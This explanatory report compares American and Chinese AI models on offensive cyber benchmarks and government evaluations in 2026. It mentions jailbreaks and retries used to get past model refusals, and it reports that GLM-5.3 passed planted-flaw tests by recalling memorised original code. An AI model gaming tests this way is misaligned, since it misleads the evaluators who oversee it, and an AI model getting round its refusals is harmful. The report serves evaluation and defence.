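# Chinese AI labs and Russian state hackers in the race for cyber-capable AI

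## Cyber-capable AI models, the actors, and how a lead is measured

Since April 2026, a few general-purpose AI models have been able to find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks with little human help. American companies built the first of these models, and Chinese laboratories build the closest rivals. The intelligence and military services of China and Russia routinely break into foreign computers, so they have good reason to want such tools. Public evidence is patchy on how close the Chinese laboratories have come and on what the two states have done with AI so far, and much of it comes from parties with a stake in the answer.

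### Finding a flaw and building an exploit

Attacking software takes two skills. The first is finding a vulnerability, which is a mistake in the code, such as a missing check on the length of an input. The second is building an exploit, which is a program or input that uses the mistake to make the system do what the attacker wants. The worst outcome for the victim is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code they choose on the target.

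Turning a mistake in code into a working exploit can take a lot of hard work. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits that work into 16 steps that a program can check. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the flawed version and the patch that repairs it, so it knows where the mistake is, and has 300 turns to exploit it. The low steps are reaching the faulty lines and crashing the program. The model must then gain controlled access to memory, first inside a sandbox (a walled-off region where V8 keeps a web page's data) and then outside it, and finally redirect the processor to code that the attacker supplies. The grading program hides random numbers in memory and checks whether the exploit can fetch them, so a model cannot pass by claiming success.

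Older benchmarks mostly tested whether a model could crash a program. CyberGym covers 1,507 known vulnerabilities, and a model scores when its input crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. A crash shows that the flaw is real and may let an attacker knock a service offline, but it does not give the attacker control of the machine. Lee and Brumley tested eight of the models publicly available in spring 2026. The models nearly always reached the faulty code and often crashed V8, but only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, on a single flaw and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own command-line tool. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws without any such help.

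### The step of April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected companies and open-source developers, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own technical account, compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this, and that the skill came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, any laboratory that makes its models good enough at programming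 should expect them to be able to build exploits, even if that was not its aim.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Anthropic then gave AISI a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5, also from April, completed it in 3 of 10.

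The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, into one index and drew a straight line through the scores since early 2025. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). On the old trend, a model like Mythos Preview would have appeared around November 2026, or at any time between July 2026 and May 2027. These figures measure a lead over the trend, not a lead over China, though people easily confuse the two.

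It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in *finding* flaws. Serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was also handing out up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI points out that older models with that much money behind them might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library that earlier AI scanners had already checked, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

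The exploits were mainly what was new in April, and the debate followed them. A list of flaws is at least as useful to the people who repair software as to attackers, whereas a stock of reliable exploits is mostly useful to attackers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's greatest concern in its internal testing was the model's ability to both build the pieces of an exploit and join them into a complete attack. Known flaws also become more dangerous. A patch shows attackers where the mistake was, and *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes how they target machines whose owners have not yet installed it. The faster a model can turn a patch into an exploit, the less time those owners have to install it.

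In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, roughly when Epoch AI's trend line would also have predicted. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that those governments no longer think anyone can keep such capabilities in friendly hands.

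### Builders and users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. Developers need many advanced chips, a great deal of data and skilled researchers to build one, but users need only an account with the developer. If the developer has published the model, users can instead download it and run it on rented hardware.

Several Chinese companies build AI models. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, makes DeepSeek V4 Pro, Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai makes the GLM models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 under the name Zhipu, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, listing in Hong Kong. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American counterpart of AISI. The internet groups Alibaba and Tencent also train large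 models alongside their main businesses. Another developer, the Beijing computer security firm 360, made its name with antivirus software.

The Ministry of State Security is China's civilian intelligence service, and the PLA Cyberspace Force is the military branch responsible for cyber operations. Russia's best-known hackers work for the GRU, the military intelligence service. Western governments attribute the group APT28 to the GRU. Russia's foreign intelligence service (SVR) and domestic security service (FSB) run their own operations.

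None of these services needs a laboratory to use AI in an intrusion. A GRU officer running a downloaded Chinese model would be evidence that Russia uses AI, but not that it can build a frontier model. Similarly, a strong model from a Beijing company doesn't prove that the Ministry of State Security has used it.

### Open and closed weights

How easily a foreign service can use a model depends on how the developer releases it. People can use a closed model, such as Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, only through an interface the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten its filters and cut customers off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers that make up the trained model), run it on private machines and modify it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists benefits of openness, including privacy, low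 cost and some kinds of safety research. But once the weights are released, the developer cannot take them back, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Comparisons between American and Chinese models are a little lopsided. In its capability tests, CAISI had the outer safeguards of the American closed models switched off to measure the most those models can do, which is more than an ordinary customer gets. Tests of an open-weight model measure roughly what any attacker can have. A Chinese open-weight model may trail the best American model by months and still be the strongest one that a hostile intelligence service can run without being monitored.

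### Narrow tasks and cyber ranges

AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular skill in a self-contained puzzle, such as taking apart a compiled program or breaking weak encryption. Many follow the capture-the-flag format, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest require ten or more years of experience. In early 2024, models solved just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Two years later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert ones. The suite is becoming too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so AISI can no longer use them to find the model's limit.

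A cyber range is a simulated network that testers build for a model to attack. One such range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on 4 subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. A run at the full limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6.

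The range is easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, which has no defenders or defensive software running, and is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that a way through is also certain to exist because the builders put one there. AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

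Ten attempts on a range are also too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between 3 and 6 successes is suggestive at best. When a model stalls at some step, AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Models were still making progress when they hit the token limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens would probably get further.

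### From points to months

CAISI boils many benchmarks down to one score per model. The method, item response theory, comes from human testing, where it sorts out how able the students are and how hard the exam questions are at the same time. CAISI treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

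and a computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results. It follows from the formula that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). A given gain in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, hard or easy. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

A model that solves 50% of tasks of a given difficulty has odds of 1 to 1. If it gains 400 points, its odds become 10 to 1, so it solves 10 out of 11, or about 91%. The same gain takes a model from 10% to about 53%, but from 91% only to 99%, so the same gap can look huge or trivial in percentages. A gap of 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.

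The arithmetic holds for tasks of equal difficulty and assumes that ability is a single quantity, which isn't quite true. In a test that covered five subjects, CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and Opus 4.6 at 999, a gap that should multiply the odds of solving a task by about 4.5. The two models solved 71% and 46% of the hacking puzzles in that test, so the odds differed by a factor of just under 3. A score for general ability is a rough guide to cyber ability, and CAISI has since fitted a separate scale for cyber.

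To measure a lag in months, testers find the earlier American model that did about as well and count the time between the two release dates. The result depends on the test. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind on narrow tasks and almost 7 months behind on The Last Ones. A lag in months also doesn't show how much models improve in that time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can handle was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. At the slower pace, a model 7 months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader can. At the faster pace, it can handle tasks closer to a third as long. A Chinese laboratory's lag could therefore stay the same in months while its models fall further behind in what they can do.

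### What each kind of evidence can show

An independent test is the strongest evidence of what a model can do. The testers set the conditions and publish the numbers, and others can repeat the work if the benchmark is public. Independent testers are not necessarily neutral, however. CAISI has a mandate to assess the AI systems of "adversary" countries and also to help advance American leadership in AI. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones where the Chinese model did badly. Some tests are only partly independent. Cheng and colleagues report that Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and that the benchmark's creators verified the results afterwards. No test of what a model can do can show that any government uses it.

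A developer's claim about its own model ranks well below that because the developer, though it knows the model best, chooses which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about 2 months behind the American frontier, while CAISI measured a gap of about 8 months. AISI's ranges and ExploitBench both supported Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview's exploits. But in April, more than 99% of the "thousands" of serious flaws Anthropic said the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld documents so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic had them at the time.

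Benchmarks don't measure what states want or do. The best public evidence of actual use is a threat report from a company whose service the attackers used, because that company can read what a suspicious account asked for and how the model responded. Outsiders rarely see those logs. Companies usually have to infer which government is behind an account from the choice of targets or from servers that the same hackers have used before. A company also sees only its own customers, so it can't detect an operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware. Threat reports therefore probably undercount the use of Chinese models in particular.

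A purchasing record, such as a military tender, is weaker evidence of use but good evidence of intent. Officials wrote it for suppliers, not to impress a foreign audience, and it shows what a particular office wanted on a particular date. It does not prove that anyone delivered the product, that it worked, or that the buyer used it against a target. The most sensitive purchases presumably never appear on a public website.

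Government allegations published without evidence rank last. Officials may know more than they can publish, such as from intercepted messages, but they also have reasons to accuse a rival, and readers cannot tell which is behind a given allegation. Allegations that come with malware samples, server addresses or named defendants deserve much more weight because other investigators can check them.

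## Government tests from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Kimi K3

CAISI published two tests of Chinese models in late 2025, and the models did poorly at hacking in both. The September test compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the gap between the two groups was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released that November, narrowed the gap only a little. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, it solved 40%, the same as V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, which uses publicly known vulnerabilities, it solved 50.5% and V3.1 solved 36.7%, while GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 each solved about two-thirds.

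### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about 8 months in general ability. The agency ran nine benchmarks in five equally weighted subjects, so hacking counted for a fifth of the score. V4 Pro's combined score was level with that of GPT-5, which dates from August 2025.

Only one of the nine benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, involved hacking. Its capture-the-flag puzzles come from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. V4 Pro scored 32%, the same as OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini and well below Opus 4.6 (46%) and GPT-5.5 (71%). The 32% is partly a prediction, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the puzzles. It used those results to estimate the model's ability, then calculated how many of the other puzzles the model would probably have solved. CAISI gives no margin of error for the score.

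V4 Pro looked strongest on public questions. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60%. One explanation is that public questions leaked into V4 Pro's training data. Another is that contest mathematics has become too easy to separate strong models, since every model compared scored at least 90%. The hacking puzzles don't fit the leak explanation well, because CAISI describes them as public too and V4 Pro did badly on them.

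Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. According to CAISI (2026), the model was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in general ability and to Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. This put it about 6 months behind US models overall but only about 4 months behind in cyber, which had been one of the weakest subjects for Chinese models in 2025.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, to rule out a faulty installation that would have made the model look worse than it is. The two main cyber benchmarks gave these scores, in percent:

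| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 was further behind at building exploits than at solving puzzles. Mythos Preview scored 2.7 times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but only 1.7 times as high on the puzzles. GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 only roughly. Opus 4.6 had scored 46% on the same puzzles in May, about 7 points more than GLM-5.2. Given the margins of error that CAISI reports for such scores, the gap could be due to chance, but GLM-5.2 could just as well be slightly weaker.

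CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 refuses harmful requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used a publicly known jailbreak, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks. Writing an exploit for a known flaw looks like ordinary security research unless the user states a criminal purpose, so an attacker who doesn't state one can get help.

### AISI's comparison of July 2026

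AISI tested the same two Chinese models separately, with its own tasks. It chose 70 of its 96 narrow tasks so that it could compare the results with those of older models. Of the 70, 18 are at the easiest of the four levels, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. Each model had five attempts at every task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best American models of February, at all four levels of difficulty. The result for the hardest level is uncertain because it had only 8 tasks, so each task counts for 12.5 percentage points. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out 5 months earlier.

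On The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, but then stalled, so on average it got about as far as Opus 4.5. The other ranges gave broadly similar results. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

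V4 Pro was more than 7 months behind the best American models on the range The Last Ones, a bigger gap than AISI's headline of "4 to 7 months". It did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released 7 months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best models at hacking even then, so stronger American models must have passed its level before that date. The headline fits GLM-5.2 much better.

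AISI also reports that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months, which suggests the gap has narrowed. It measured this in unpublished internal tests, so outsiders can't check whether the narrowing is a trend or Z.ai produced one unusually good model.

### Working out GLM-5.2's lag

The lag in months comes from simple subtraction. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 131 days before GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June. It released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, 204 days before. An average month has 30.4 days, so GLM-5.2 was 131 / 30.4 = 4.3 months behind on the narrow tasks and 204 / 30.4 = 6.7 months behind on the range. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, also gives 4.3 months for the narrow tasks. (He is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

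This estimate is less precise than its decimal place suggests. The two estimates differ by 73 days because that is the time between two successive versions of Opus. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the narrow tasks, AISI might have matched it with an older model and reported a lag two months longer, even though GLM-5.2 would have been almost as capable.

The calculation also shows only when American models passed the level that GLM-5.2 reached in June, not how far they advanced afterwards. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, so by 16 June it had been in use for 70 days, and GLM-5.2 scored well under half as much on ExploitBench. The lag behind Mythos Preview was therefore at least 70 days and would keep growing until a Chinese model reached the same level.

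If Chinese laboratories stayed 131 to 204 days behind at every level, one of them would match Mythos Preview between 16 August and 28 October 2026. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of the earlier American trend, and Chinese laboratories might follow that trend without making the same jump. Epoch AI's trend line reaches the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026. A laboratory following that line 4.3 months late would get there in March 2027, about 11 months after Anthropic. The June results are compatible with either estimate, and AISI cautioned that they do not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the jumps of April.

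### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together and published the results on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests. The table uses figures from UK AISI and CAISI. Two of them, the American score on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's lack of full exploits, come from their charts as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

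| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions of The Last Ones, in ten attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

A score of 32% on ExploitBench corresponds to about 5 of the 16 steps per flaw, and 76% to about 12. Kimi K3's points came from the lower steps, such as reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and it never ran its own code on the target. The American models did so for about half the flaws. This is the clearest sign in the official results up to July of a gap in the skill that made the April models alarming. But 41 tasks are too few to prove that Kimi K3 lacks the skill altogether, because a model that succeeded on one flaw in 14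 would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41.

Kimi K3 did better on the range, completing the whole attack once in ten attempts. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview did in April. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. AISI had drawn much the same conclusion about Mythos Preview, which appeared 100 days before Kimi K3.

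But one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps uses all ten runs and is less favorable to Kimi K3. It averaged 17 steps and Opus 4.6 had averaged 16, which makes the lag 161 days, or 5.3 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi similarly estimated that the model's overall abilities were at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

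UK AISI and CAISI did not name the leading American models, so readers cannot tell from the joint test which earlier American model Kimi K3 matched on ExploitBench. The leading models averaged 76% in the joint test, while Mythos Preview had scored 57% in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier. GLM-5.2's score rose by only 3 points between the two tests, so a change in the set-up probably explains little of the difference. The joint test most likely included American models stronger than Mythos Preview.

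In CAISI's chart of cyber ability over time, published with the joint test, Kimi K3's position is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions also reflect other kinds of hacking task. If Kimi K3 is unusually weak at exploits but ordinary at the other tasks, the chart understates its cyber ability. UK AISI and CAISI therefore give Kimi K3 a wider margin of error.

### How far to trust the results

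CAISI's numbers are worth checking against somebody else's, because CAISI works for a government that wants American models to win. When it published the DeepSeek test in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the test showed that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI.

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on different tasks and also matched it with Opus 4.6, which supports CAISI's result. A lag of 4 months does little to promote American dominance, although it would suit an official who wanted to warn about China. AISI isn't fully neutral, because Britain is an American ally and AISI gets early access to American models, but it has a reputation to protect. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) calls AISI's technical credibility world-leading.

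The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on its own machines and found the same pattern. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) places GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but describes it as less reliable. GLM-5.2 could use sophisticated techniques in short tasks but solved none of the multi-stage attacks in the CyScenarioBench suite, on which both American models performed better. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that suite at the end of 2025, and closed models began solving its tasks in early 2026. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which also suggests a lag of some months on long attacks. Neither Chinese model solved anything in Irregular's hardest suite, which requires new vulnerability research on real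 targets.

The private companies Semgrep and Graphistry each found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These findings can be consistent with the ExploitBench results because the tests cover different tasks. The companies' benchmarks covered finding vulnerabilities and investigating security incidents, while ExploitBench starts from a flaw the model already knows about. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It concludes that the evidence supports GLM-5.2 as an assistant in security analysis, but not parity with the Mythos models in building exploits.

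A more serious worry is that the official testers may not have got the best out of the Chinese models. Results depend on the instructions, tools and number of tokens a model gets. AISI did not tune these for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. The token limit could matter a lot for Kimi K3, which thezvi says uses many tokens. A model that uses more tokens on each step will reach the limit earlier in the attack, even if it could have gone further.

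Attackers can also combine models. dualuse's *deepseek v4 thinks different* tested V4 Pro and an older Z.ai model, GLM 5.1, on ten break-in scenarios. The two tended to solve different ones, and together they did as well as Claude Opus 4.7. This is one security researcher's test, and the pair had twice the token budget of either model alone. But a real attacker has no reason to use only one model, and the government tests score each model separately, so they don't measure any gain from combining them.

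CAISI tested the American models without their outer safeguards, so the measured gap is probably wider than the one an attacker would find in practice. GLM-5.2 kept its built-in refusals in these tests. They probably had little effect on its ExploitBench score, since it never refused ExploitBench tasks in the separate safeguards test. V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, mainly ones that involved reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

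Anyone can rerun ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but developers can also train on its 41 flaws, on purpose or by accident. Private tests such as PortBench and The Last Ones are harder to train for, but outsiders can't check the scores. In the joint test, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones. The results are more convincing because the public and private tests agree.

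None of these tests can cover a Chinese model that its developer keeps in-house. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all release their models for download, so the testers could get them, whereas the American models compared with GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from the public. If a Chinese company or ministry had a stronger model that it never released, the real gap between the two countries would be smaller than the published one. American companies also have unreleased models, which has the opposite effect. The figures describe models that the labs have let others use, which are the ones that matter for most attackers.

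### The lag as preparation time

AISI cares about the lag mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose an American company develops a closed model with a dangerous new hacking skill. Until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same skill, the company can keep attackers from using its model while letting defenders use it to find and repair flaws in their systems. AISI calls this period preparation time and measures it at 4 to 7 months.

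Judged by the narrow tasks, defenders had from 5 February to 16 June to prepare for the skills of Opus 4.6. Their time to prepare for Mythos Preview's exploit-building began on 7 April and had not ended by mid-July, since Kimi K3 could not build a single full exploit. Judged by the range tests, however, preparation time was already running out. Defenders of small, poorly protected networks could no longer count on attackers needing an American model.

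The argument assumes that attackers cannot use the closed model in the meantime, whether through false accounts or by getting around its refusals. It also assumes that the right defenders have access. Few had access to Mythos Preview, so a hospital or a town council benefited from those months only if it installed the patches that others wrote. Organizations that don't install them may even end up worse off, since attackers learn about the flaws from the patches.

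Preparation time also has to allow for larger gains in ability as American models improve. thezvi wrote in July that the months are "denser now". On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a much harder range than The Last Ones, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Around the same time, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, was about that far behind the closed frontier. No model had completed The Last Ones until April, so a lag of 6 or 7 months now means a much larger difference in ability than it did a year before.

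Zero Energy is still easier to break into than a well-run company's network in some respects. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI cautioned that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

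Even so, Haigh told organisations to act as if time were short. He advised them to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, and disconnect old systems that nobody can patch or monitor properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but said it had become more urgent.

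## GLM-5.3 and the claim that a Chinese model matches Mythos

On 14 August 2026, three weeks after the joint British and American test of Kimi K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said the model was nearly as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 built exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. This is the best evidence so far that a Chinese laboratory has caught up with the American models of April. It is much stronger for building exploits than for carrying out long attacks, and the scores for finding flaws provide rather little evidence.

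### Z.ai's announcement

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released 59 days earlier. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", the company wrote in its launch post (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Post-training is the training a developer does after the base model is built. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai kept the GLM-5.2 recipe but gave the model more simulated workspaces, and more varied ones, to practise in. The recipe includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

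Z.ai calls the hacking skill "emergent". Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that cyber ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training. But Z.ai also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both accounts can be true if the model practised finding flaws and also got better at exploiting them. Even so, GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence than Mythos Preview that good programming ability brings hacking skill without specific training, since Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview for exploits. GLM-5.3 does suggest that a laboratory with a decent base model can add a lot of hacking skill in two months.

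Axios reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, giving access only to selected security partners. By 2 September the weights were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and other people had published compressed versions that run on smaller machines. One set had more than 74,000 downloads, according to noze. In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 is at that level, one became widely available in less than four months.

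The model card gives these scores for GLM-5.3, its predecessor and two leading American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, exploits built within 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

These are the developer's own figures. Baptista and Chen (2026), reporting the launch for Reuters, noted that nobody had independently verified them. Their report also attributes the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5, but the model card labels that column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Z.ai did not run the American models on ExploitGym, as noze points out, so those two numbers come from someone else's set-up.

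### Finding flaws

The headline result was on CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 beat every other model Z.ai listed. It led Fable 5 by 0.7 percentage points, or about 11 of the 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran each task once. Chance can move a score on that many tasks by nearly 2 points in either direction, so the results don't show which of the three models in the table is best.

A tie on CyberGym is also weak evidence that two models are equally capable. Kimi K3 scored 80.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%, but neither had achieved a full exploit in the government test in July. Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, about the same as GLM-5.2, but did much better on ExploitBench when CAISI tested both. The models have become too good at CyberGym for it to separate them. Epoch AI describes the same problem in April, when scores on several of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to the maximum,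 which hid how far ahead Mythos Preview was at building exploits.

This also explains what was right and wrong in the June claims about GLM-5.2. The CyberGym scores fit the results from Semgrep and Graphistry, which had rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models. Axios also reported that its ability to carry out tasks by itself rivalled that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. But being good at finding bugs was not enough to match Mythos Preview. A month before announcing that model, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. CAISI put GLM-5.2 at about the level of Opus 4.6, so it is unsurprising that GLM-5.2 found bugs well but rarely exploited them.

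Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the flaws Mythos was finding, often more cheaply. It adds that AISLE, a startup that in April had played down the flaws Anthropic showcased, now claimed to beat Mythos in several tests. AISLE sells a competing product, so its claim deserves the same caution as Z.ai's.

Irregular then found a reason to distrust bug-finding scores in general. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model had presumably seen the original code in training. A model that remembers the original can find the planted flaw by checking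 what has changed.

A model can spot a planted flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it remembers. An attacker can't use this method to find a new flaw in real software, because the code the model remembers already contains the flaw. A test with planted flaws can therefore make a model look better at discovery than it is.

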